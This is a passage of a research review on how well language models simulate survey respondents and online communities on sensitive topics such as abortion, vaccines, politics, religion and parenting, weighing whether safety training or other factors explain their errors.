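A model's general caution about a sensitive topic should push its answers toward a neutral option, whichever side the person being represented is on, while disapproval of a particular view should shrink that view's share of the answers. Total variation and Wasserstein distances don't show the direction of an error, so they can't distinguish caution from disapproval.

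*Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* does measure direction, by sorting the answers to ten American survey questions on subjects such as refugees and gay marriage into socially desirable, undesirable and safe. On government help with health insurance, for example, more spending is the desirable answer, less is undesirable, and no change is safe. The three post-trained models tested leaned toward the desirable answers, which looks more like disapproval than caution. But on every question with a desirable answer, that answer was also the more left-wing one, so a liberal lean would have the same effect.

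Asking what "this respondent" would think, instead of what "you" think, reliably reduced the excess of desirable answers for Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini. Both models evidently had some information about the less desirable answers that the usual wording did not bring out.

### Fictional villains

Villains are an extreme case of disapproved characters. *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Moral RolePlay, a benchmark built from 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. Jean Valjean, the reformed convict of *Les Misérables*, is at the top level, and Joffrey Baratheon, the cruel young king of *Game of Thrones*, is at the bottom. Each model received a character's profile and a scene, and was told to play the part as an expert actor. Another model then listed the inconsistencies between the performance and the character's traits, and rated the severity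 of each from 1 to 5.

The score for a portrayal is:

S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1M + 0.15T

where D is the total severity of the inconsistencies, M is the severity of the worst one, and T is the number of times the character speaks. The table shows the average scores, along with each level's share of the larger collection from which the researchers drew the test.

| Moral level | Average score | Share of the larger collection |
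|---|---|---|
| 1. Moral paragons | 3.21 | 23.6% |
| 2. Flawed but good | 3.14 | 46.3% |
| 3. Egoists, who put their own interests first | 2.71 | 27.5% |
| 4. Villains, who set out to do harm | 2.62 | 2.6% |

Most of the decline occurs between flawed-but-good characters and egoists. A shortage of examples probably doesn't explain it, since egoists are more common than paragons in the collection. But the total decline of 0.59 is fairly small. One extra inconsistency of the mildest kind lowers the score by at least 0.5, and speaking four fewer times lowers a character's score by 0.6 even without any extra inconsistency.

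Among villains' negative traits, hypocrisy (3.55), deceit (3.54) and selfishness (3.52) had the highest average penalties, while cruelty had a lower one (3.33). Models often replaced scheming with open hostility. In a scene between two manipulative rulers, GLM-4.6, the Chinese model that played villains best, wrote a tense battle of wits, while Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match with insults and threats. Francis Begbie, the violent brawler in *Trainspotting*, was one of the five easiest villains for models to play.

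Yi and colleagues attribute the decline to safety training, which rewards honesty and helpfulness. Some of their results don't fit this explanation well. Developers don't train assistants to avoid loyalty, yet the penalty for loyal paragons (3.43) was about the same as for manipulative egoists (3.42), and the penalty for loyal villains was higher (3.74). Each character has several traits, so it is hard to attribute a penalty to any one trait.

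Yi and colleagues also argue that strongly safety-trained models, such as Claude, are disproportionately affected. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 ranked only 10th and 16th of 18 models on villains, but their scores fell by 0.48 and 0.45 between the second and third levels, close to the average of 0.43. Grok 4's score fell by 0.56 and Qwen3-Max's by 0.65. The comparison includes no base models, so it can't show how much post-training contributed to any decline.

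### Whether villains resemble real groups

A model's portrayal of fictional villains is weak evidence of how it represents real groups. An author can define a villain by deceit or cruelty, but no political or religious community consists of such people, and those who hold unpopular views usually think of themselves as decent. Answering a survey also only requires choosing between answers, which is much easier than keeping up a deception through a conversation. A novel provides no response distribution to compare with the model's. The judge is also a model, and may miss the same things as the model it grades.

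Models may still make the same type of mistake when portraying real people. A model that turns a calculating villain into a shouting one might also portray an opponent of immigration as crudely hostile and omit the reasons such people actually give. That would be a caricature even if every multiple-choice answer were right. Moral RolePlay doesn't test this. The closest evidence from real people comes from SimBench, where the leading models did worse than an even guess on a Machiavellianism test but better than one on conspiracy beliefs.

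### Completed answers about abortion

The abortion-stigma questionnaire covers a very sensitive topic, but an assistant has no obvious reason to avoid any of its common answers. Sharma and colleagues set aside Llama-3.1-8B's refusals and compared the completed questionnaires with the answers of 627 American women who had had abortions. The table gives the average score on each part of the questionnaire as a percentage of the maximum. Higher scores mean more stigma.

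| Who answered | Self-judgment | Worry about others' judgment | Condemnation by the community | Isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real women | 50% | 29% | 46% | 35% |
| GPT-5.4 | 40% | 53% | 44% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 17% | 25% | 28% | 29% |
| Llama 8B | 39% | 56% | 23% | 42% |
| Llama 70B | 22% | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| OSS-20B | 30% | 41% | 58% | 38% |

All five models portrayed women as judging themselves less harshly than the real women did, and four portrayed them as more worried about what others would think. Training a model not to shame women might explain the first error but wouldn't explain the second. Both errors could come from text by journalists and campaigners, who often write about the hostility that patients face, though the study didn't examine training data.

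Five reproductive-health experts who reviewed the results pointed out that a woman can be at peace with her decision and still fear other people's reactions. The combination is therefore plausible for an individual, even though the models' averages don't match the sample's.

The models also overstated how common secrecy was. When asked how often they had withheld information about the abortion from someone close, 36% of the real women said "never". None of the models' 9,401 answers was "never", so each model's total variation distance from the women on this question was at least 0.36. Llama 70B chose "more than once" 97% of the time, and OSS-20B chose "once" 98% of the time. Sharma and colleagues kept the randomness low, which favours a model's most likely answer and probably explains some of this uniformity. But the most likely answer could still have varied more between personas.

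Four of the five models reversed a racial difference. In the human sample, Black women worried less about judgment than White women with otherwise similar traits, by 0.40 points on a scale from 0 to 3. The four models portrayed Black personas as significantly more worried than White ones, by up to 0.22 points. All five models also portrayed women with only a high-school education as more isolated than those with some college, whereas in the human sample the pattern was the opposite.

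On religion, the models usually got the direction of the difference right but often exaggerated its size. Very religious women scored 0.26 points higher on self-judgment than somewhat religious women, while the gap in OSS-20B's answers was 0.79.

These errors look more like stereotypes about disadvantage than the suppression of a view. The human figures come from a single sample of clinic patients, in which the racial difference was distinguishable from zero but most other differences between groups were not. The prompt also told the models to answer as a "thoughtful, emotionally aware" woman. When the researchers removed this phrase, four models still made Black personas more worried, three of them significantly.

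### Vaccine hesitancy

Refusing a vaccine is a better example of a disapproved view, because developers generally train assistants to give mainstream medical advice. In *Can A Society of Generative Agents Simulate Human Behavior*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2025) simulated 100 Americans based on a large survey from the COVID-19 pandemic. The simulated people read news and each other's posts, then gave a probability for each of four answers, from definitely refusing a vaccine to definitely accepting it. In the real survey, 45% of people were hesitant at the start, meaning they would probably or definitely refuse.

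Hou and colleagues adjusted the stated probabilities to bring each model as close as possible to 45%:

p̃ᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σ pₖ^(1/T)

where pᵢ is the stated probability of answer i. Values of T above 1 even out the probabilities without changing their order. Suppose a simulated person gives the four answers probabilities of 2%, 8%, 30% and 60%, so that the chance of hesitancy is 10%. With T at 2, the highest value the researchers tried, it rises to 24%, which is still far below 45%.

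Even with the best setting of T for each model, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.2 missed the real figure by more than 20 percentage points. Hou and colleagues suspect that training had biased both models toward accepting vaccines. Llama 3.1, Phi and Qwen, which were also post-trained assistants, came within about 0.6 points, so post-training doesn't always prevent a model from matching real hesitancy. But the researchers had chosen T to produce this match, so the match is weak evidence that the models understood hesitant people.

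Flattening could also explain the large errors. If 45% of people were hesitant and 55% were not, a model that always gave the majority's answer would understate hesitancy by 45 points, even if its training had nothing to do with vaccines.

### Models with fewer safeguards

In one study, models with fewer safeguards were worse at identifying hate speech, the opposite of what we would expect if safeguards suppressed accurate answers. Selvaganapathy and Nasim (2026), in *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit*, had models identify hateful text while playing political personas. Models with few safeguards were right 64.1% of the time, compared with 69.0% for models with more. The size of the gap is uncertain, because the 2025 version of the study reported 78.7% for the models with more safeguards.

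The models with few safeguards took on the political personas more readily. This could make them better at portraying people with disapproved views, but a model can change its answers a great deal without moving closer to those of real conservatives or liberals. Accuracy at identifying hate speech doesn't measure how closely the answers match either. Selvaganapathy and Nasim also caution against attributing the difference to safety training alone, because the released models they compared differ in other ways.

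Personas affect models' judgments on sensitive topics despite ordinary safeguards. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B labelled more text as hateful when it played left-wing personas, whichever side the text attacked. Two larger models were more sensitive to attacks on the persona's own side.

The closest thing to a matched comparison uses the same models with and without their refusal behaviour. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three open models the traits of real respondents to a 2024 Taiwanese election survey, along with their answers to 28 questions, and had the models predict each person's answers to 14 others. The researchers then removed the pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusals in each model and repeated the test.

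| Model | Exact answers correct, original | Refusals removed | Spread ratio, original | Refusals removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 120B | 51.3% | 45.2% | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 52.1% | 52.0% | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 47.6% | 45.4% | 0.67 | 0.45 |

Removing refusals did not make any of the models more accurate overall, and it made two models' answers less varied. This doesn't show that safeguards improve portrayals, because the removal procedure can damage a model's other abilities. The procedure also leaves most effects of post-training in place, including any tendency to favor one answer over another.

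The most sensitive question asked people to place themselves on a scale from 0 (independence for Taiwan) to 10 (unification with China). The original models were right only 23% of the time on average, while a random forest, a statistical method trained on other respondents' answers, was right 56% of the time. Ku and colleagues suggest that safety training may have made the models hedge. However, hedging toward the middle would narrow the range of answers, and gpt-oss and Qwen gave answers that were more spread out than people's, with spread ratios of 1.24 and 1.12.

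Gemma fits the hedging explanation better. Its spread ratio on this question was 0.82, and removing its refusals raised its accuracy from 12.0% to 18.5%. The same change lowered gpt-oss's accuracy from 28.2% to 18.6%.

The models also did badly on the two other questions with eleven options, which asked how much people liked a party (30%) and a candidate (25%). The number of options can't be the whole explanation, though, because the random forest was more accurate on independence than on either of these questions.

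### Sensitivity against its rivals

Models make large errors on subjects that few people would call sensitive. On jokes in SimBench, leading models did worse than guessing that answers were evenly split, and Meister and colleagues found it harder to steer models on books than on politics. Models can also do very well on some highly contentious questions. Morris, Leff and Enns tested simulated copies of survey respondents for the polling company Verasight in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* One system came within 2.1 percentage points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump, but was off by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. How often pollsters ask a question seems to matter more here than how sensitive it is.

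Models do give nearly uniform answers to some contentious questions. In *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026), a model was right 95% of the time about whether Americans were registered to vote, but it gave nearly the same answer for every respondent on the 2024 presidential vote and on several questions about US policy towards Gaza.

That study combines a model's predictions with real answers and gives the predictions more weight the more they improve the estimate. The predictions got no weight on 40 of 133 questions, 13 of which concerned Gaza, Ukraine or the 2024 vote. Caution about controversial subjects could explain the result on those 13, but all three subjects are also recent, so the model may have had less text about them.

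Large errors about a group whose views are unpopular with developers don't by themselves show that disapproval caused the errors. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026), a Pew Research Center report, found that simulated surveys were especially error-prone for Republicans and for Black adults. Disapproval of conservative opinions might explain the errors for Republicans, but not those for Black adults. A chapter of the same report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), describes exaggerated differences between groups and some questions on which nearly all simulated respondents gave the same answer. Those problems also occur on harmless subjects.

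Human entropy is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out, because contentious questions often divide people evenly. None of the studies of villains, abortion, vaccines or hate speech compared its topic with a harmless one that divided people just as evenly.

### What a matched comparison would need

To test for an effect of disapproval, researchers would need pairs of questions that differ in whether post-training discourages one of the answers. The questions in each pair should have the same number of options and the same entropy in human answers. They should also match in roughly how often pollsters have asked them and in how informative the personas are about the answers. Raters would have to decide which answers count as disapproved before seeing the model's results.

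The test should include disapproved views that most of the group holds. Suppose 30% of a group holds a disapproved view and a model estimates 10%. Suppression could cause this error, but so could flattening, which underestimates any minority view. If 70% hold the view, flattening would raise the model's estimate above 70%, while suppression would lower it below 70%. Harmless questions with the same 70/30 split would show how much flattening to expect.

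To test the effect of sensitivity, researchers need a separate comparison that uses only questions on which every common answer is acceptable. For instance, they could ask women whether they had told a close friend about an abortion and ask others whether they had told one about a job interview, then select groups whose answers split similarly. For both comparisons, they should test the base and post-trained versions of a model with the same method and count refusals separately.

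These tests would also need trustworthy human answers. People may hide embarrassing behaviour or unpopular opinions from an interviewer, so a survey can understate the views the test is about. A model that described those views accurately would then appear to exaggerate them. Anonymous questionnaires would reduce this problem, though some people might still answer dishonestly.

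## Case studies of political, religious and parenting communities

People who would hide an unpopular opinion from an interviewer may state it freely in an online forum whose members share it. Forums also have norms that survey categories don't capture. A poll may count two people as conservative Protestants even though one posts in a forum for Trump supporters and the other in a forum for homeschooling parents, and the members of these forums reward quite different arguments and jokes. To portray such a community, a model has to reproduce how its members talk as well as what they think. Besides flattening and exaggeration, the model's errors may include omission (leaving out a group or a view) and softening (making a group seem milder than it is).

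### Naming the community

Telling a model which community it is speaking for does not reliably make its comments more realistic. In *Handle with CARE*, Wen, Lim and Ma (2026) collected 9,947 comments from 207 Reddit communities about news of the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020. For each post, they kept up to five of the most upvoted direct replies. Two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote one comment per post with each of three prompts. The first prompt contained only the article, the second added the community's name, and the third also added the community's self-description and told the model to reason step by step.

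GPT-5 labelled the tone of every real and simulated comment with words such as "sarcastic" or "indignant". The researchers sorted the 362 resulting words into 141 groups of synonyms and classed each as positive, negative or neutral in attitude. A simulated comment matched on tone if any real comment on that post had a tone from the same group.

| Prompt | Attitude matched, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Attitude matched, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Tone matched, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Tone matched, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
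|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article only | 63% | 59% | 41% | 36% |
| Article and forum's name | 62% | 63% | 40% | 42% |
| Name, description and reasoning | 60% | 62% | 37% | 38% |

Giving the forum's name helped only Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored lower than the older model without it. A tone chosen at random matched the community's attitude 40% of the time, and the tone of the most upvoted real comment matched it 68% of the time. Even without the forum's name, the models scored much closer to the real comment than to chance, presumably because most people react to the same news in similar ways.

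The forum's name did help the models tell generally negative communities from generally positive ones, and it made their overall use of sarcasm more realistic. About 22% of the real comments were sarcastic. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share was 37% when it was given only the article, 30% when it was also given the forum's name, and 22% when it was also asked to reason step by step. But the last prompt had the lowest tone match for this model, so Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the overall rate of sarcasm without using it in the right places. Both models were also too negative about news that communities had received neutrally or well, which is the opposite of the error that softening would have produced.

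Naming the community improved Gemini 2.5 Pro's tone match in 79 communities and worsened it in 85. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the match improved in 95 and worsened in 75. Wen and colleagues take this as a sign that naming a community helps some groups and disadvantages others. They decline to say which kinds of community benefit, because they lack expertise on so many of them.

Chance could account for much of the unevenness. Each community had only about 11 posts, so a single changed comment moves its score by about 9 percentage points. If naming the forum made no real difference, a split at least as uneven as 95 to 75 would occur about one time in seven. Chance is less likely to explain the harm from adding the description and the reasoning. With that change, Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores improved for 59 communities and worsened for 93, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's improved for 53 and worsened for 86. Splits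 this uneven would each occur by chance less than one time in a hundred.

Survey data show similar unevenness. Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, gave two open models personas based on American respondents to the World Values Survey and compared more than 70,000 answers. The personas did not clearly improve the results overall. Results for most questions hardly changed, while those for a few questions and some under-represented groups got much worse.

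### Recognising what a community values

A model might write unconvincing comments and still recognise which comments a community likes. *VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 75,000 comments from 15 Reddit forums about gaming, science, politics, advice and general questions. Half were popular comments, in the top 5% of their forum by votes, and the rest were ordinary ones, below the 70th percentile. The score is the chance that a model ranks a random popular comment above a random ordinary one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1.

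| Model | Comment only | With the forum's description and the comment it replied to |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, prompted | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3 4B, trained on the forums' votes | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 3 4B, trained on the forums' votes | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| ModernBERT, one model for all 15 forums | 0.73 | not reported |
| ModernBERT, a separate model for each forum | 0.74 | not reported |

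Small models trained on votes clearly beat larger models that had only a prompt. ModernBERT, which classifies text but doesn't write it, did best. It had an advantage because it gave a probability for each comment. The language models answered only "high" or "low", which usually lowers this kind of score.

Goyal and colleagues conclude that a model must be trained on a community to recognise its values. Norms did differ between forums. Friendly, supportive language was the strongest sign of a popular comment in the advice forums, but was weakly associated with less popular comments in the gaming, science and political ones. However, separate ModernBERT models for each forum scored only 0.01 higher than a single model trained on all of them. The single model may have learned local norms too, since a comment's subject often reveals its forum.

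With a plain prompt, the language models missed more than 80% of the popular comments. Goyal and colleagues suggest that safety training taught the models to confuse "desirable" with "sanitised". In 150 errors they read, GPT-4o often rejected short, witty or profane comments that the forum had liked, which fits that explanation. But the prompt asked whether a comment was in the top 5%, although half the test comments were. A model that took the question literally would answer "no" most of the time, whatever its training. Other prompts cut the misses by almost 30 percentage points, and the study did not include base versions of the prompted models, so the safety training explanation is a guess.

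Political forums were the easiest for nearly every model. With a plain prompt, GPT-4o scored 0.62 on them and 0.55 on science forums. This agrees with the surveys in which politics was an easy subject. However, none of the three political forums, r/CanadaPolitics, r/PoliticalDiscussion and r/socialism, is conservative. The benchmark has no religious or parenting forums.

### Training a model on a forum's text

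If training on a community's posts greatly improves a model's ability to predict the community's answers, the model presumably contained little information about that community beforehand. *Community-Cross-Instruct* (He, Chu and colleagues, 2024) studied five political forums and three about diet. GPT-4o used comments from each forum on a shared topic to generate questions and the answer each forum would give. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 on the open-ended questions, then tested them on four-option multiple-choice questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on topics outside the training. "Named" means that the prompt asked for the answer that best fitted the forum's members.

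| Forum | Llama, named | Llama, named and trained | GPT-3.5, named | GPT-3.5, named and trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/Liberal | 58.3 | 61.1 | 63.9 | 65.1 |
| r/NeutralPolitics | 54.2 | 65.0 | 67.5 | 67.5 |
| r/Anarcho_Capitalism | 52.2 | 56.5 | 58.7 | 71.7 |
| r/Conservative | 52.5 | 65.2 | 69.6 | 65.2 |
| r/AskThe_Donald | 57.5 | 56.5 | 61.2 | 63.0 |
| r/keto | 65.2 | 63.6 | 61.0 | 63.5 |
| r/WeightLossAdvice | 61.5 | 62.5 | 63.5 | 62.5 |
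| r/EDAnonymous (eating disorders) | 50.0 | 54.9 | 58.8 | 61.8 |

Given only the forum's name, both models scored at least twice the 25% expected from guessing. Training then raised scores on politics by an average of 6 points for Llama and 2 for GPT-3.5, and scores on diet by about 1.5 points for both. The models evidently had most of the useful information before training, although a name such as r/Liberal reveals its members' politics even to someone who has never read the forum.

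No community gained consistently from training. Training helped Llama most on r/Conservative but made GPT-3.5 worse there. When the test covered the same topics as the training, GPT-3.5 gained most on r/Liberal, rising from 45.8% to 62.5%. Judging by the percentages, each political forum probably had only about 40 test questions, so two answers could move a score by 5 points. r/WeightLossAdvice gained little, and He and colleagues suspect this is because the models had already seen plenty of text about it, but they did not count how much.

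GPT-4o also wrote the answer key. The researchers prompted it to use only the comments and had people check its answers, but any stereotypes it had learned could still have entered both the training and the test. And since the key gives each forum a single answer, the test can't detect whether a model flattens disagreement within a forum.

In a related study, *Improving and Assessing the Fidelity of Large Language Models Alignment*, Chu, He and colleagues (2024) compared simulated tweets with real ones from six communities concerned with diet and body image. They identified the communities by tracing who retweeted whom on Twitter, then trained a Llama 3 model on up to 10,000 tweets from each community and had it write new ones. For comparison, they gave a version without this training 250 of the community's tweets in its prompt. The table gives the distance between numerical encodings of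 the real and simulated tweets, where smaller is better.

| Community | Examples in the prompt | Training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keto and diet | 1.19 | 0.50 | −58% |
| Against eating disorders and diet culture | 0.84 | 0.42 | −50% |
| Body image | 1.25 | 0.74 | −41% |
| Promoting eating disorders | 1.16 | 0.82 | −29% |
| Healthy lifestyle and weight loss | 1.11 | 0.82 | −26% |
| Weight-loss drugs | 0.90 | 1.99 | +121% |

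Training improved the realism of the model's tweets most for keto dieters, but it made the tweets about weight-loss drugs much less realistic. Even so, an annotator who knew these communities preferred the trained model's tweet in 248 of 300 pairs drawn equally from all six. The gains depend both on what the model lacked before training and on how easy a community's style is to copy.

The untrained model portrayed the community that promotes eating disorders about as closely as it portrayed keto dieters, and training improved the portrayal half as much. Developers would want an assistant to avoid this community's views more than those of any other community here, so if disapproval were the main obstacle, the untrained model should have portrayed it worst and training should have helped most. The result is only weak evidence against an effect of disapproval, because example tweets in a prompt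 may overcome a reluctance that would appear without them.

Chu and colleagues then gave the trained models a screening questionnaire for eating disorders. The model of the pro-eating-disorder community scored 45 on concern about weight and shape, the keto model scored 33, and the other four scored between 13 and 17. The ranking is plausible, but no members of these communities filled in the questionnaire for comparison. The researchers also kept only the most common of 50 answers to each question, which removes any sign of disagreement.

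### Liberals and conservatives

Several studies of political groups use moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into harm, fairness, group loyalty, respect for authority, and purity. In surveys, liberals stress harm and fairness, while conservatives give more weight than liberals do to the other three. *Investigating Political and Demographic Associations in Large Language Models* (Smith-Vaniz, Lyon et al., 2025) gave a questionnaire based on the theory to GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a DeepSeek model and an uncensored version of Vicuna, and compared their pooled answers with those of 1,174 liberals and 500 conservatives from a 2009 study.

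Some prompts specified only a liberal or conservative perspective. Others described a person in detail, such as a 61-year-old Protestant who owns a hardware store in a small town in Iowa. The table gives the size of the difference between models and people in standard deviations, so 0 is a perfect match on average.

| Moral concern | "Liberal" | "Conservative" | Detailed liberal | Detailed conservative |
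|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 0.24 | 0.82 | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Fairness | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Loyalty | 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.89 |
| Authority | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 2.64 |
| Purity | 0.03 | 0.49 | 0.15 | 2.30 |

Whether the prompt gave a simple political label or a detailed description, the models matched real liberals more closely than real conservatives on nearly every moral concern. Detailed descriptions of conservatives produced more accurate answers on harm and fairness than the simple label did, but those answers greatly overstated conservatives' concern for authority and purity. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues see this as stereotyping.

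Part of the error is flattening, or too little variation among the simulated conservatives. On authority, the difference between their average answer and that of human conservatives rose from 0.44 points on a six-point scale with the simple label to 1.38 with the detailed description. The difference roughly tripled in points but grew more than fivefold when measured in standard deviations. The human sample was the same both times, so the simulated conservatives' answers must have become more alike as well as more extreme.

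The human sample may not have been a fair match for the detailed conservatives. The volunteers had a median age of 32, and a churchgoing shopkeeper of 61 could well care more about authority and purity than they did. Some of the apparent exaggeration may therefore be a real difference between kinds of conservative.

The simple "conservative" prompt barely changed the models' answers, moving them at most 0.32 standard deviations from the defaults, whereas the "liberal" prompt moved answers about authority and purity by about 1.8. By default, the models tended to agree with moral statements of every kind. A model that agrees with everything will seem to respect authority and value purity, so its "conservative" answers may reflect a tendency to agree more than any representation of conservative views.

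Other studies support the finding on authority but not the one on purity. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* found that models exaggerated Republicans' concern for loyalty and authority but hardly distorted their concern for purity. Llama 3 8B, however, tended to understate all three. In *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023), an older GPT model erred in the opposite direction. When it described itself as liberal, the moral concerns it reported were further to the right than real liberals' and, on one measure, closest to those of conservatives.

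A short political label may also be a poor way to draw out what a model knows. *Political Plasticity* (Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues, 2026) asked models 200 yes-or-no questions about economic and personal freedom. Most models changed few answers when their general instructions told them to take a left or right position, even when the instructions listed positions on nine issues. Showing models four political questions with left-wing or right-wing answers changed more answers, especially on economics and in larger, newer models. The study did not compare the answers with people's, so it measured how far models' answers moved but not whether they matched what conservatives believe.

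In politics, the best-documented errors are exaggeration and flattening, with some softening in how post-trained models describe the two American parties. Post-training probably contributes to the exaggeration, since post-trained models portrayed groups as roughly twice as far apart as they really were, and their base versions did not. But post-training includes much more than teaching a model to refuse. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues pooled their uncensored model with the others, so their results can't isolate the effect of refusal training, and removing refusals did not improve overall accuracy in Ku and colleagues' Taiwanese test.

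### Religious groups

Few studies compare a model's portrayal of a denomination with what its members say. SimBench's largest group losses were for religious practice, but it didn't separate denominations such as Baptists and Methodists. In the abortion-stigma study, models often exaggerated the effect of devoutness, but the study covers only women who had had abortions, and they are not typical of very religious people.

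Models' default opinions match those of some religious groups better than others. Santurkar and colleagues scored how closely models matched each American religious group, with 1 as a perfect match. OpenAI's base model davinci was closest to Catholics (0.792), nearly as close to Protestants (0.787), and further from atheists (0.759). The post-trained text-davinci-003 was closest to agnostics (0.716) and atheists (0.713), and further from Catholics (0.701) and Protestants (0.694). This suggests that post-training made the model's opinions more secular, though the two models differed in other ways and the gaps are small. Both models matched Orthodox Christians least well.

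According to *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025), the default opinions of DeepSeek-R1, a newer model, also matched those of most religious groups poorly, with Jewish respondents as the exception. This result doesn't show how well the model can portray believers when asked to.

Benchmarks that do distinguish denominations generally test doctrine. *FaithfulBench* (2026) compared the official texts of seven Protestant traditions, from Lutheran to Anabaptist, on everyday pastoral questions. The texts supported the same practical advice on 78% of the questions, and the Protestant part of the benchmark uses only questions drawn from those, so it leaves out differences between denominations by design. *When AI Is Your Pastor* (2026) adapts its marking to Catholic and Orthodox teaching, and penalises a model for treating defined Catholic dogma as private opinion.

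A model could score high on such a test and still portray believers poorly. Many Catholics treat parts of church teaching as a matter of private opinion. A model that had every simulated Catholic accept all of it would pass the test but miss these differences of opinion. Official texts also can't show how weekly churchgoers differ from people who attend only at Christmas.

Language models can leave out smaller religions even when they never refuse to answer. In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), four models assigned religions to invented people, usually "Christian" or "unaffiliated". Hindus, Jews and Muslims were rare or absent in most of the groups tested. This omission may simply be flattening at the level of a whole population. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also made 43% of women Christian but only 6% of men, though American women are only somewhat more likely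 than men to be Christian.

Models also tend to leave religion out of their own advice. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) asked 1,125 Americans whether they would expect religious ideas, practices or leaders to come up in conversations about various ethical and personal questions. 53% of people saw a place for religion or ethics in discussions of existential questions, while models brought up religion in 3% of their answers to them, according to Deseret News' *Studies find religious bias in AI models* (2026). The two figures measure different things, so the true gap may be smaller. A developer might also prefer an assistant that doesn't raise religion unasked.

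Stereotyping may be worse for religions with fewer followers in the West. *Divine LLaMAs* (2024) examined the emotions that models attributed to people of different faiths. The models portrayed the major religions of America and Europe with more nuance and stereotyped Hindus and Buddhists more strongly. They also refused more often when asked about Judaism and Islam. Less text about Hindus and Buddhists in the training data could explain the stereotypes. The study compared models' descriptions with each other rather than with believers' own accounts.

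Models may contain better information about religious groups than their answers show. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) examined how a language model internally represents groups defined by both religion and party, such as Catholic Democrats. In one small component of the model, the distances between these groups had a correlation of 0.61 with the distances between their real survey answers. Noise in the data would have limited even a perfect match to a correlation between 0.84 and 0.96, depending on the type of group. A model that stores this information doesn't necessarily use it when it answers a question.

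The evidence on religion therefore suggests that models omit small faiths and exaggerate or stereotype devout people and Eastern religions. Little is known about how much they understate the differences within a single denomination. Models have sometimes refused to answer when assigned a religious persona, but none of these studies shows that refusal training distorts the answers they do give.

Existing survey data make better tests possible. *Mind the Gap* (2026) uses nationally representative Pew surveys of religious belief and attitudes from 12 Asian countries and territories. Surveys like these often record how frequently people pray or attend services, so researchers could compare models' answers with those of devout and less devout members of the same faith.

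### Parents

There is very little direct evidence on parents. *Simulating Family Conversations Using LLMs* (Ye and Gao, 2024) had two models, Mixtral and GPT-4 Turbo, play both parent and child. The parent followed one of four styles from developmental psychology. An authoritarian parent sets strict rules without explaining them, an authoritative parent combines rules with warmth and reasons, a permissive parent is warm but sets few rules, and an uninvolved parent stays detached. Each conversation had 12 messages, and the researchers judged the results mainly by reading the conversations.

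The parenting styles were generally recognisable, but the uninvolved parents were sometimes too attentive. They gave detailed answers, asked about the child, and could be hard to tell from permissive parents. In one of Mixtral's conversations, a supposedly uninvolved parent offered to go through a maths problem and sympathised with the child's wish for a puppy. Mixtral's simulated children also asked for help with maths homework in most conversations, so the topics varied little.

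This looks like softening. Ordinary helpfulness training could have caused the error, since it teaches an assistant to help whoever writes to it and a child's question about homework closely resembles a user's request. The prompt may also have contributed, because it instructed the uninvolved parent to meet the child's basic needs. Mixtral was able to play a distant parent after seeing five sample replies, which largely corrected its behaviour. Ye and Gao didn't test a base model, so their study can't show whether refusal training made the simulated parents kinder. They also compared the conversations with textbook descriptions of the four styles, which leaves open whether real uninvolved parents talk that way.

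The evidence here doesn't establish how accurately models portray parents' views on discipline, feeding, schooling or childhood vaccination. SocioBench covers family and gender roles, but its respondents were adults in general, whether or not they had children. Hou and colleagues studied adults' attitudes to COVID-19 vaccination for themselves, and a parent may reason differently about a child's measles vaccine. Results for political or religious groups can't substitute for evidence about parents.

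*Posting Patterns of Members of Parental Subreddits* (Sabri and Elsherief, 2025) covers about 2.19 million posts by some 667,000 users in 55 Reddit forums for parents. The forums include ones for Catholic parenting, Muslim parenting, attachment parenting (a style that stresses physical closeness), homeschooling, breastfeeding and formula feeding. Researchers could use these posts to run tests like those of Wen and colleagues, checking how well language models represent groups that disagree about how to raise children.

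The posts would still be an imperfect record of what parents think. About 60% of the forums' users posted only once, while the most active wrote some 3,000 posts. People also tend to ask for advice when something has gone wrong, so a model that reproduced a forum perfectly might portray its members as more anxious than they are. To check this, researchers would need to survey the members with the same questions they put to the model.
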